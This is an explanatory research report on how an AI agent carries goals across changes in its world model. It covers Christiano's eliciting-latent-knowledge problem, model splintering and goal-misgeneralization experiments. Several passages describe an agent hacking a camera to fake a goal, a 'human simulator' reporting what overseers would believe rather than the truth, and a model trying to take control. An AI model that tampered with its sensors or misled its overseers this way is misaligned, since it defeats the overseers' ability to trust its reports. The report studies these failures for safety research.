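The bridges so far match things in the new model with things in the old one, such as atoms with elements or latitudes with distances on a disc. An agent can also build a bridge by predicting what its sensors will show and then working out which state of the old model would best explain those readings, without identifying anything in the new model. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described this possibility formally. He worried that an AI might learn to answer people's questions in this way, but the same mathematics applies to an agent carrying a goal from an old model to a new one.

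### Two bridges for one cat

In Christiano's setup, a person's model of the world has four parts, (S, P, Ω, O). S is the set of possible histories of the world. P gives each history a probability, so it includes the laws of physics as the person understands them. Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos, and O gives the observation that each history would produce. (This O is unrelated to the ontologies O₀ and O₁.) The AI's model is (S′, P′, Ω, O′). Its other three parts can differ from the person's, but Ω is the same because both models have to predict the same videos.

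The intended bridge, c, sends each history in S′ to the history in S that describes the same events. If the AI models the world as small parts that move around, c groups the parts into objects. The indirect bridge is

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)).

To calculate c*(s′), the AI uses its own model to predict the video that s′ would produce, then uses the person's model to infer what probably happened, given that video. The result is what a person would believe after watching the video. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) calls a program that answers questions using c the "direct translator" and one that uses c* the "human simulator".

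Suppose the goal is to have a cat in a certain room, so U is 1 if there is a cat and 0 if there isn't. A camera films the room. The three relevant old states are a real cat, an empty room, and an empty room with a hacked camera that shows a cat. The new model has a counterpart for each. In the person's model, before anyone watches the video, the real cat has a probability of 10% and the hacked camera 0.01%. Both produce the same video, so c* sends both new states to the same mixture, 99.9% real cat and 0.1% hacked camera, and the agent values each of them at 0.999. Under c, the agent values the real cat at 1 and the hacked camera at 0.

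Suppose the agent can either try to lure a cat into the room, which works 90% of the time, or hack the camera, which works 99% of the time. With c, luring is worth 0.9 and hacking is worth 0. With c*, luring is worth about 0.90 and hacking about 0.99, so the agent hacks the camera. This is Ring and Orseau's delusion box again, even though the programmers wrote the goal about the room, not the readings.

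### Why the indirect bridge is so short

An agent that has changed ontologies still has its old model, so it already has P, O and O′. The program for c* only needs an instruction to predict the video and update the old model on it. That instruction has the same length however complicated the two models are. The program for c has to specify which arrangements in the new model count as a cat, and do the same for everything else in the old model.

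In Christiano's own setting, the AI also has to learn the person's model, so c* is not so short. The comparison is then roughly between the length of c and the length of the person's model. He still thought c* could easily be shorter. People may arrive at their model by searching for simple ones that predict well, which would make it short, and there is no similar reason for c to be short. He wasn't very confident in this argument. It could fail if some general condition picks out c without anyone writing c down. For example, a program that searches for de Blanc's best bridge has the same length for every pair of models. Christiano considered a similar possibility and found it a bit implausible.

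The shared cases barely count against c*. Suppose they include 1,000 real cats filmed by untampered cameras. c* gives each recorded match a probability of 99.9%, so a two-part code using c* needs only about 1.4 bits to encode all 1,000 matches. Each known case of a hacked camera with a normal-looking video adds about 10 bits to c*'s total. If c takes 5,000 more bits to write down than c*, the agent needs about 500 such cases before c gives the shorter total code.

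Those cases are hard to collect, because someone has to know about the hack even though the video looks normal. Builders who stage a hack can record the match, but they know about the hack from something other than the video. A slightly longer bridge that infers what a person would believe from the video and the builders' notes would fit the staged cases too. It would still fail when someone hacked the camera without leaving a note. Christiano considered making the observations so elaborate that c* would become long as well, for example by having AI assistants design new sensors. He suspected that c* could stay short by using a simple summary of what the assistants would do.

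Mistakes in the records make the problem worse. If a hack fools the builders into recording a real cat, c* matches the record and c doesn't. Christiano and colleagues point out that training would then favor the human simulator, because it copies the mistake.

The shortest-utility rule fails in the same way, and more easily. If every shared case has an unhacked camera, the function "the camera shows a cat" gives the old value in all of them. It fits exactly, so it doesn't incur the 1.4 bits. It is also harder to detect. If the builders stage a hack while a cat is in the room, the match records a hacked camera, which counts against c*, but the value is 1, which is what the function gives. V can use any shortcut through the sensors that a bridge can, since V can be U applied to c*.

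### Changing the scene

A bridge returns a whole old state, and the old model predicts what would happen if someone changed that state. This allows a check that values alone don't. Christiano's version uses changes that people can describe in words, such as turning the camera slightly to the left. Let t be the change, f(t, s) its result in the old model and f′(t, s′) its result in the new one. The bridge passes if

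c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′)).

Changing the scene and then translating should give the same answer as translating and then changing the scene; that is, the two steps should commute. De Blanc's criterion uses a similar comparison for the agent's own actions.

Here t is replacing the camera, and in the starting state the camera is hacked and there is no cat. The table below rounds c*'s 99.9% up to certainty. It covers an ordinary hack, which affects only the old camera, and a hack that spreads to any new camera. The old model doesn't allow for hacks that spread.

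| Bridge | Type of hack | Translate, then replace | Replace, then translate | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | ordinary | empty room | empty room | yes |
| c* | ordinary | real cat | empty room | no |
| c | spreading | empty room | hacked camera | no |
| c* | spreading | real cat | real cat | yes |

The check works on the ordinary hack. With the spreading hack, it favours the wrong bridge because the old model wrongly predicts that a new camera would reveal the empty room. This error makes c fail, while c* passes because everything the agent can observe behaves as if there were a cat. So the check helps against tampering whose effects the old model predicts correctly, but can backfire otherwise.

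The shortest-utility rule has no old state to apply f to, so it can't use this equation. A designer could add a weaker requirement, for example that replacing a camera shouldn't change V in the new model because it never changes U in the old one. If an ordinary hack makes the old camera show a cat, "the camera shows a cat" would fail this test, because its value drops from 1 to 0 once the new camera shows the room. But the requirement covers only changes whose effect on U doesn't depend on details that U ignores. It doesn't cover opening the door, which might let out a cat that is awake but not one that is asleep, even though U is 1 in both cases before the door opens.

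Christiano liked the commuting requirement but couldn't see how to make it work, because the AI has to learn f′, the meaning of "replace the camera" inside its own model. It could learn an f′ that turns the hacked camera into a real cat. Then both sides of the equation give a real cat, and c* passes. If every camera in the training data was honest, this f′ would fit the data, because replacing an honest camera leaves the cat where it is. An agent undergoing an ontological shift avoids part of this problem because its new model already predicts the effects of its own actions, so it doesn't need to learn f′ separately for those. The loophole remains for changes that people can describe but the agent can't make.

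### Penalising the human simulator

The Center also looked for ways to penalise c* directly. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A program called the predictor works out what the vault's camera will show. A second program, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train the reporter only on cases simple enough for them to judge. In those cases the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers, so something else in the training has to favour the translator.

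A length penalty can stop favoring the translator over the human simulator as predictors grow. The human simulator has to contain a person's entire model of the world, but that model stays the same size, while the translator's definitions of the person's concepts in the predictor's terms can get longer. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. The translation is fairly easy if the predictor represents the room as rigid bodies. If it uses molecules, then atoms, then fields, each change can make the translation longer, and eventually the human simulator is shorter.

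A limit on computing time is more likely to favour the translator. The human simulator has to work out what a person would infer, which can be hard, while the translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. However, the person's inferences may be easy in all the training cases. In a predictor with 10¹³ variables, looking up the answer could then take longer than simulating the person. It was left open whether a set of training questions with hard enough inferences would favour the translator.

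They also considered penalising reporters that rely on late stages of the predictor's calculation. The diamond's fate should be settled before the video is, so a translator could stop earlier than a reporter that predicts what people will believe. But a robber might tamper with the camera first and steal the diamond only if no one can find out. Once the tampering is complete, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, although the robber hasn't yet decided whether to take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can predict either the truth or what people will believe would then answer "safe" before the translator could answer.

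In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes the main ones and how each could fail. Some suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state, because the human simulator always gives the same answers for the same video. A bad reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed. In the cat example, it would use some irrelevant detail of the state to pick "real cat" 99.9% of the time and "hacked camera" the rest. Its answers would then vary, but not according to whether anyone had hacked the camera. This also means that requiring a bridge to return a single old state instead of probabilities doesn't rule out c*.

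Another proposal penalises jumps in the answers. Suppose a robber puts up a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the undisturbed room. The first attempt takes a second, the next half a second, and so on, until the tenth is too fast for the camera to catch. The translator's answers hardly change between the ninth attempt and the tenth, but the human simulator's answer jumps from "stolen" to "safe". The penalty would therefore help if similar events had similar representations inside the predictor, but they may not. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, for example, inserting the word "not" barely changes the representation, even though the sentence now describes a very different world.

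A proposal closer to the commuting requirement was to use the reporter itself to define f′. To find out what would happen if the diamond were gone, we make the smallest change to the predictor's state that gets the reporter to answer "gone", rerun the later calculations and check whether the reporter's other answers are plausible. The Alignment Research Center describes a reporter that would pass this check. It simulates a person if one small part of the state looks normal. If that part has been altered, the reporter reads the alteration as a coded description of a hypothetical and answers as a person would about that hypothetical. Writing the code into the state takes a smaller change than removing the diamond from the predictor's model, so the procedure would always select it.

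A method has to handle these counterexamples if it is to work whatever the predictor looks like inside, but they aren't evidence about how often training produces a human simulator. The case against c* is even weaker for an agent that picks the shortest bridge, because the agent already has the old model and its length doesn't count toward the bridge's.

### An agent that can only imagine atoms

Trying to avoid the problem by never letting the agent change its ontology could go wrong, as Arbital's version of the diamond maximiser shows. Its programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei or quantum mechanics, so they let it consider only universes made of classical atoms, with up to 10¹⁰⁰ particles spread over 10⁵⁰ light-years. Every universe the agent can consider therefore contains atoms that can count toward the goal.

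The agent then sees the results of quantum experiments. No ordinary atomic universe explains them well, and a hypothesis that lists every odd result as an exception gets longer with each experiment. The simplest atomic hypothesis that fits is probably that an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. An agent that believed this would try to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe that contains the computer. A diamond it made in a laboratory would be a pattern in the computer's memory, so the agent would give it no value. Arbital says it isn't obvious what such an agent would do.

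This is c* applied to a very flexible old model. The agent takes the readings that the quantum world produces and looks for the atomic history that best explains them. The commuting requirement wouldn't help, because the simulated world responds to each of the agent's actions exactly as the real one does. A few known matches would help. If the agent had a record that a certain quantum state corresponds to an ordinary diamond, a bridge that mapped that state to computer memory would break the constraint. Arbital's agent has only its readings, so it has no such record.

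### Where the problem stands in 2026

*MechELK* (Park, 2026) reads a model's internals to try to recover what it knows but doesn't report. The paper reports finding this knowledge in 78.3% of the cases where the model's own answer was wrong or evasive. This is encouraging, but researchers can score such a test only on questions they can already answer, and a method that recovered what well-informed people believe would do equally well on those.

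*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead trains a model under several levels of oversight, so that it learns how its answers should depend on the quality of the evaluator. In use, the model has to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The prize contest had produced similar ideas, and the Alignment Research Center objected that a model could learn to imitate a somewhat better evaluator than any in training, who can still miss some tampering. Labelling each example with its level of oversight makes that imitation harder. But the model may have learned only how the training examples were produced, which doesn't determine how it answers at a level of oversight absent from training.

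The Alignment Research Center changed its approach. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes examining why the predictor expects the camera to show a diamond. In ordinary cases, the reason is that the diamond is there. If a different mechanism produces the same picture, the system raises an alarm. This avoids writing out c, because no one has to find "diamond" in the predictor's model. The system only has to detect that the usual explanation no longer holds.

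However, an AI that protected the diamond with some new technology might also set off the alarm. The Center has considered distinguishing protection from tampering by removing parts of the AI's plan. An incomplete tampering plan tends to leave some cameras showing the diamond and others an empty vault, while an incomplete protection plan usually leads to a theft that every camera shows. But if a burglar is hacking the cameras and the AI is defending them, removing half of the AI's defence also makes the cameras disagree, so the honest AI appears to be tampering.

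*Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, by a researcher who left the Center in January 2025, raises an earlier difficulty. Any explanation of an AI's behaviour must accept some facts without explaining them, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". If "the model tells the truth" became one of those facts, the explanation would leave out what it was supposed to reveal. In a 2026 reply, the Center says it now aims to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system and to accept unexplained facts only about data from outside. Separating the computation from the outside data still takes work, which the Center has postponed until it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

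Christiano returned to the Center as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. In November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

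*Returning to ARC* is tentative about the difference between c and c*. Christiano believes that a good explanation of the patterns in a model's observations would help define goals in terms of what causes those patterns. He adds that the Center hasn't spent much time on this recently because it can't yet find such explanations, even for the simplest networks. In a reply to a comment, he describes using an explanation of a model to estimate the chance that an investigation of an incident would find something badly wrong. He expects the estimate to jump when the model starts trying to take control, unless the investigators would never notice the attempt. He says that handling such cases still requires the philosophical work of referring to the causes of our observations, not just the observations.

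## What this means for model splintering and concept extrapolation

The hacked camera is an example of what Stuart Armstrong calls model splintering. In the old model, a cat and a picture of a cat always occurred together, but in the new one, either can occur without the other. In Armstrong's version of the sensor problem, an agent's model has five features for the objects around it and five more for what its detectors report about them. If the two sets always matched while the agent was learning its goal, the goal could be about either. Armstrong wants the agent to notice this when it starts to model situations where the two sets differ, and to ask for more information. An agent that looks only for the shortest answer adopts one of the two goals and has no reason to notice that the other also fit.

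### Armstrong's formalism

Armstrong describes a model as a triple, M = (F, E, Q). F is a set of features. E is the set of environments, which are the combinations of feature values that the model covers. Q contains the model's predictions, given as the probability of one set of environments conditional on another. For an ideal gas, F contains pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas, E contains ordinary conditions, and Q is the ideal gas law. Q doesn't have to give a probability for every pair of sets. For example, the ideal gas law gives the temperature if the other three features are known, but it gives no probability for the pressure if only the volume is known.

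In this report's terms, the old states are E and the new states are the new model's environments E*. The new model is a refinement if its predictions, translated through the known matching q, are at least as good as the old ones. Armstrong leaves open what mixture of accuracy and simplicity makes predictions good. The van der Waals equation refines the ideal gas law by accounting for the volume of the molecules, which differs from gas to gas. The old environment "a litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure" becomes a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on, and q maps all of these back to the old environment.

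Armstrong later allowed the link between two models to be any relation that conserves probability. If a bridge covers every new state, each old state's probability must equal the total probability of the new states mapped to it. Suppose the old model in the temperature example gave "hot" a 20% probability, while the new one gives high-energy gas 18% and the superposition 2%. If the other states already match, the superposition has to map to "hot". Neither length rule uses this kind of evidence, though it is weak because Armstrong lets the new model improve on the old probabilities afterwards.

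Any reward function that agrees with U on the shared cases is a refactoring, so there are many refactorings. A *natural* refactoring V must also have a simple definition in terms of U and the new features, and those features must be simple themselves. The refinement splinters U if two natural refactorings differ by more than a small error. Armstrong admits that "simple" and "small" are vague, and suggests using algorithmic simplicity to define "simple". He adds that it matters a great deal whether a new feature is "temperature" or "divergence from standard temperatures".

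Read this way, Armstrong's condition is close to the shortest-utility rule with K(V | U). But the rule takes the single shortest V, whereas Armstrong checks whether all the short ones agree.

### Features that splinter and goals that splinter

Armstrong gives two definitions of a splintered feature. In the earlier one, which concerns bridges, a feature splinters when no single natural map from new environments to old ones extends q. In the later one, which concerns utility functions, he turns the feature into a goal, worth 1 when the feature has a certain value and 0 otherwise, and asks whether that goal splinters. A feature can splinter under one definition and not the other, because a bridge has to get every old state right and a yes/no goal doesn't.

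A goal can splinter even when the bridge from the new model to the old one doesn't, as in the carbon-13 example. Suppose a sorting machine's old model describes objects only as red, blue or green, and its goal is to collect red ones. The new model adds shape, and so far the machine has sorted only red cubes, blue eggs and green eggs. The shortest bridge keeps colour and drops shape, because shape alone doesn't separate blue from green, so it maps a red egg to "red". But "colour = red" and "shape = cube" are equally short utility functions that both fit the old values, and they give a red egg different values. If the program can call U, the colour version becomes one unit shorter, which is too small a gap to trust.

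The old categories can also splinter when the goal doesn't. Suppose the old model has only two kinds of object, which turn out to be red cubes and blue eggs, and the goal is to clear a conveyor belt, with one point for each object removed. A red egg belongs with the cubes if the bridge sorts by colour and with the eggs if it sorts by shape. The two bridges are equally short, so length doesn't settle which category the red egg belongs to, but removing it earns one point either way.

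### Rubes and bleggs

Armstrong's main example uses two kinds of object invented by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Rubes are smooth red cubes that contain palladium and don't glow in the dark. Bleggs are furred blue eggs that contain vanadium and do glow. The old model has two features, red and smooth, and predicts that an object is red exactly when it is smooth. The goal U is the number of red objects. The new model adds two features, cube and dark, where "dark" means that the object doesn't glow. Then every function of the form

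V = α·red + β·smooth + γ·cube + δ·dark, with α + β + γ + δ = 1,

is a refactoring of U. A rube has all four features and scores 1, and a blegg has none and scores 0. The weights can be negative, and Armstrong gives an example in which the weight on red is −1:

| Goal | Rube | Blegg | Furred red cube | Blue, otherwise a rube | Red, otherwise a blegg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
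| Count smooth | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight all four equally | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| cube + ½·smooth + ½·dark − red | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | −1 |

The last goal does no harm while the features stay correlated, though it looks badly wrong. If the machine can see only that an object is red, its model predicts that the object is also a smooth, dark cube, so the machine expects a score of 1. The goal does harm when the machine encounters a blue cube and values it at two rubes.

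The furred red cube is worth 1 − β, which could be any number. Choosing the shortest goal leaves four candidates, each of which counts one feature. Three of them give the furred cube 1, and "count smooth" gives it 0. Bridges that map the cube to one of the two old kinds, rube or blegg, split in the same way. A bridge could instead keep the old features and forget the new ones, which would make the object "red and furred", a combination that the old model ruled out. U still gives it a value, because the builders wrote U as a count of red things. "Count the smooth ones" would have had the same value in every situation the old model allowed, but it would give the furred cube 0, so the answer depends on which wording the builders happened to choose.

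More detail doesn't always cause splintering. Suppose the new model divides the colours into red, reddish-purple, bluish-purple and blue, but every reddish object is still a smooth, dark cube. Then all the natural refactorings still agree.

Armstrong also shows why he needs the word "natural". If one more ordinary rube is added to a world with a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs, the goal "count red objects, except that one" agrees with U on all the old objects, so it is also a refactoring. Singling out one object among a trillion takes about 40 bits, so both length rules would reject the exemption unless the object had a short description, such as "the newest". Rejecting it is usually right, but a reader of Armstrong's post imagined a factory manager who keeps one rube and one blegg on display for visitors. A good sorting machine should leave those two alone, and it would need a shared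 case to learn that.

### Translating in two steps

A natural refactoring of a natural refactoring may not be natural. Suppose a machine learns to count red objects in a factory where all red objects are cubes and all blue ones are eggs. Outside the factory, colours and shapes are mixed. The machine can see only colour at first and later gets a sensor for shape.

If the agent leaves the factory before it gets the sensor, the only natural way to extend its goal is to count red objects everywhere. When it then gets the sensor, the cases its old and new models share include red eggs, which it has already been counting, so it has to keep counting red objects. If it gets the sensor inside the factory, counting red objects and counting cubes are equivalent there. They differ outside, so the goal splinters when the agent leaves. A direct translation from the first model to the last one also splinters.

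Going through an intermediate model lets an agent avoid the ambiguity only because that model couldn't represent the ambiguity. The builders may have wanted cubes all along and never had to say so. Armstrong therefore recommends looking for splintering directly from the model in which the agent learned its goal, rather than from the latest translation of that goal.

This matters more for the shortest-utility rule. When the machine leaves the factory, the rule gives red eggs a value that nobody specified, and the next step treats that guess as data it must fit. The shortest-bridge rule also ends up with colour on this route, but its guess stays in a separate bridge. The agent can therefore compose the two bridges and compare the result with other short bridges that go straight from the newest model to the oldest. With the shortest-utility rule, the agent can make the same comparison only if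 it has kept U and the original matches, which the rule doesn't require.

Small errors can also build up. If each translation may differ from the previous one by 1%, the tenth may differ from the original by about 10%, even though every step looked natural.

### Keeping more than one candidate

Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman define concept extrapolation as extending a feature or concept from one world model to another. They call it value extrapolation when the concept is a goal, preference or reward. One of their examples is a reward for lowering carbon dioxide in the air, as measured by detectors that an AI could hack.

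The definition doesn't mention simplicity, so the two length rules are only two possible ways to extrapolate, and each commits to a single answer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) criticises a similar habit in science, defended by the economist Milton Friedman, of using simplicity to choose among hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. The alternative is to make predictions under all the plausible hypotheses.

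For the rubes, the range could be the four goals that each count one feature. Suppose the machine can either pick up a furred red cube for certain or try for an ordinary rube with a 60% chance of success. Trying for the rube is worth 0.6 under every goal. The furred cube is worth 0.75 on average but 0 under one of the goals, so a machine that maximises the average takes the cube, and a machine that maximises the minimum tries for the rube. A machine that picks one of the four tied goals could do either, depending on its programming language.

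The machine could also ask. Two questions are enough to identify the right goal among the four:

- Does a smooth red egg that glows count?
- Does a furred red cube that glows count?

If both the egg and the cube count, the goal is redness. If only the egg counts, the goal is smoothness, and if only the cube counts, the goal is cube shape. If neither counts, the goal is darkness.

Armstrong would have an AI ask, or become more cautious, exactly when its reward splinters, and become very cautious if it splinters a lot. This is more efficient than asking constantly, and it gives the AI a reason to be cautious at a particular moment. But the AI still needs a measure of simplicity to decide which candidates to consider. Among all the refactorings, the furred red cube can have any value, so the minimum would be minus infinity and the average meaningless.

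Asking people also works only if they know the answer. Armstrong separates preferences that people have but haven't fully expressed, where more questions help, from preferences that are themselves unsettled. His example is honour, which has meant reputation, chastity, integrity and vengeance, among other things, though people in many societies would have felt sure that it was one thing. He thinks that happiness will splinter in the same way, and that people will have to choose which pieces to keep because their existing preferences won't settle it.

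An agent could use either rule to decide when to ask, by listing the answers that are almost as short as the shortest and checking whether they agree. The two lists raise different questions. Here "almost as short" means within two units, in the rough measure used for carbon-13:

| Case | Do the short bridges disagree? | Do the short utility functions disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| Furred red cube, when the goal is to collect rubes | yes | yes |
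| Red egg, when the goal is to clear the belt | yes | no |
| Red egg, when the old model had three colours | no | yes |
| South Pole, when the goal is to reach the edge of the Earth | yes | no |
| Infected clear water that is already matched to "clear water" | no | no |

In the conveyor belt example, the bridges raise a question whose answer doesn't affect the goal, though it might matter for a later instruction. In the South Pole example, the utility functions don't raise an important question, because the constant 0 is much shorter than any alternative. No method based on U and q can raise the question about the water, because both kinds of clear water are shared cases and every refactoring gives them the same value, so someone who cares about health has to raise it.

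### CoinRun

Training a neural network involves a similar choice, because many goals usually fit the training data. Experiments on trained networks are only weak evidence about the length rules, because none computes a description length exactly and "simple" often means easy for a particular network to learn. The networks learn from rewards or labels, which are values, so the results are more relevant to the shortest-utility rule than to bridges. A critic of Armstrong's post pointed out that most networks never change their ontology. A classifier that has seen only black cats and white dogs may fail on a white cat, but its features have not changed.

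The best-known experiment is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). It used the video game CoinRun, in which an agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training but in random places during testing. In the tests, the agents still dodged obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level.

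Langosco and colleagues expect agents to adopt substitute goals that are easier to learn than the intended one, perhaps because they use simpler features or give more frequent feedback. They didn't measure how simple the goals were. They found that the part of the network that chooses moves and the part that predicts reward had learned different substitute goals, so it may be wrong to look for one utility function inside such an agent.

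Agents did much better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find it anywhere. Under the exact form of the shortest-utility rule, one misplaced coin would rule out "go right".

Without such levels, ordinary testing won't reveal the problem. In two of the maze games in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), every training method scored well on levels where the intended goal and the substitute coincide. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows more generally that training an agent in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead it to pursue the wrong one elsewhere.

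Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, used the game to test value extrapolation at Armstrong and Gorman's company, Aligned AI. They trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right. Their own agent then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any rewards. From the images it collected, their algorithm, ACE, produced two candidate reward functions, which corresponded to getting the coin and going right. One version of the agent maximised the average of the two. For another, a person looked at an image that scored highly under each candidate and chose the correct one. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels:

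| Agent | Extra information | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | none | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | none | 59.13% |
| Average of two candidates | images from 50 new levels | 65.42% |
| Candidate chosen by a person | the same images and one answer | 71.70% |

About half of the improvement over the standard agent came from keeping both candidates, and the other half from one bit of human feedback. This supports asking a human rather than committing to one candidate, although the best agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. ACE is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how it found the candidates or whether simplicity played a part.

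### Faces with conflicting labels

Aligned AI also released an image benchmark for the same problem. In the labelled images, smiling faces always have the word "HAPPY" written on them and unsmiling faces always have "SAD", so a classifier could learn to read either the face or the word. The unlabelled images include smiling faces marked "SAD" and unsmiling faces marked "HAPPY". An algorithm has to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words, without any labels for the conflicting images.

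The final test has equal numbers of all four combinations. A classifier that handles the two familiar combinations correctly and guesses on the others gets 75%, so only scores above that are very informative. When Aligned AI released the benchmark, the company's best method scored 92.5% with conflicts in only 10% of the unlabelled images. An earlier algorithm, DivDis, tends to work best when about half of those images have conflicts.

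The benchmark gives the algorithm the number of candidates to look for, which an agent in a new situation wouldn't know. More than two rules also fit the labels, including "happy if either the face or the word is happy" and "happy only if both are". These are longer than the rules that read one feature, so a preference for short rules would rank them lower. But someone who wanted to be sure that a person was happy might well want both signs.

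### Does the simplest goal win?

In a 2020 experiment described in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), networks were trained on images that each combined a handwritten digit, 0 or 1, with a photograph. Every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck, so either one was enough to classify the image. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph didn't change their answers. Larger networks and several standard remedies didn't help. The 2026 paper reports that the strongest components inside such networks do respond to the photographs. So a network can represent the more complex clue without using it in its answers, which is encouraging for methods that look for several candidates.

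Some developers hope that simplicity will favour the behaviour people intended. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes the idea that human feedback may be close enough to correct that the simplest fit leaves out people's mistakes. In CoinRun, however, the agents learned the wrong goal even though the reward was exactly correct on every training level.

It is often unclear which goal is simplest. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several measures that researchers have used, including the number of straight pieces in the boundary between two classes and how easily a feature can be read from an untrained network. Its own experiments use tasks where the answer depends on whether an odd number of k chosen bits are 1, with k as the measure of complexity. The paper suggests that these measures usually agree in practice because they all reflect how much information it takes to describe a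 function.

But two maze experiments gave opposite results. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs, following colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to reach objects such as red crosses and blue rings, then tested each one on 276 pairs of objects. Their agents mostly followed shape. Both teams used convolutional networks or similar image-based agents. The descriptions "colour = yellow" and "shape = line" are equally long, so description length predicts neither result.

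The amount of data matters too. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) comes closest to testing the rules in this report. It uses a two-part code to predict which features a network will rely on. With little data, the shortest code uses a simple shortcut that is sometimes wrong. With more data, encoding the shortcut's errors takes more bits than using a longer description of a better feature. On a partly synthetic benchmark, as the amount of data grew, networks switched features in the same order as the best two-part codes.

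For example, if a shortcut is wrong in 2% of cases, encoding its errors takes about 0.14 bits per case, so a correct rule that is 1,000 bits longer gives a shorter total description after about 7,000 cases. If the shortcut is never wrong in training, the correct rule's total description stays longer however much data there is. Kasetty and colleagues also find that less data is sometimes better, because it keeps networks from learning complex but unreliable clues. Their results support the two-part version of the shortest-utility rule as a description of what networks do.

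Some networks also seem to learn a preference for simplicity from their training tasks. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on tasks of varying complexity. Given new examples in their input, the transformers picked the simplest sufficient type of hypothesis, even though they could have used a more flexible one.

Brown and Young trained some agents to reach one object and then, in a second stage, another. These agents often kept valuing features of the first object that played no part in the second stage, so they hadn't simply adopted the easiest goal that fitted their latest task. Brown and Young modelled this with ten numbers, which training adjusts until the current goal object reaches a target value. In this model, training to completion makes the smallest adjustment that reaches the target. The result is the goal closest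 to the old one that fits the new task, and it need not be the shortest goal that fits.

Their fitted model also predicts how a goal generalizes to new objects. If its values start at zero, an agent that learns to reach a red cross should value a blue cross about 63% as much and a red plus sign about 29% as much. These figures are specific to one network design and one kind of maze, and the researchers trained each agent only once.

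When the two objects shared a feature, the order of the two stages sometimes changed what an agent ended up preferring. This resembles the sorting machine, whose final goal depended on whether it left the factory before or after it could detect shape. In the mazes, though, order explained little of the overall variation, and a version of the model that left out order predicted the agents' choices almost as well.

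## Whether simplicity tracks what the agent valued

Brown and Young's results describe how networks extend their goals, but they don't establish whether a short translation of a goal is likely to be faithful. People who have written about ontological shifts disagree about this.

### An old goal doesn't settle a new one

Stuart Armstrong argues against using any formula to carry preferences into a new model. His example is a diamond maker that encounters carbon-13 for the first time. Its training is consistent with treating carbon-13 as carbon or as another worthless element, so a method that picks one adds an assumption, whether or not its designer notices. Armstrong concludes that preferences in one model don't determine preferences in another. He would instead consider the larger goal the diamonds serve, the agent's other goals, and any preferences about how its preferences should extend.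 An agent that also loves beauty has a reason to accept carbon-13, while one obsessed with purity has a reason to refuse it.

One response to the Alignment Research Center's work on hidden knowledge gives a similar example. In it, a surgical robot turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image. Every organ looks normal, but the dog starves because its reversed molecules can't use ordinary food. Mirror-imaging a diamond does no harm. A method that safely extended both "healthy" and "diamond" would have to distinguish the changes that matter to us, and it couldn't do so from the geometry alone, which is the same in both cases.

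The best reply to Armstrong's argument is that it applies equally to prediction. Any finite set of observations fits many laws, and scientists still do well by preferring simple ones. So the argument shows only that extending a goal requires some prior, and simplicity might be a good one. However, as with grue, later observations can correct a bad prior about physics but not a bad prior about goals.

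Armstrong's remedy also has a gap, because the larger goals come from the old model too. "Make a wedding ring" settles the carbon-13 question only because rings and weddings have obvious counterparts in the new model. A goal of pleasing a god of purity would itself have to be translated first.

An agent could also avoid the unclear cases. If it made diamonds only from carbon-12, it would lose about 1% of its carbon and never have to decide whether carbon-13 diamonds count. This works well when clear cases are plentiful, but it doesn't help someone who wants to reach the edge of the Earth, because the Earth has no edge.

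### Simplicity as the designer's choice

Colthurst agrees that something has to be added, and thinks the designer should add it deliberately. Simplicity is one of his meta-preferences, alongside smoothness and symmetry. He says evolution gave him a liking for sugar, a fear of spiders and a brain that mostly believes in quantum wave functions, but no way of turning the liking and the fear into preferences about wave functions. He wonders whether the problem lies one level higher, since he knows how to do the translation but keeps feeling that it's wrong.

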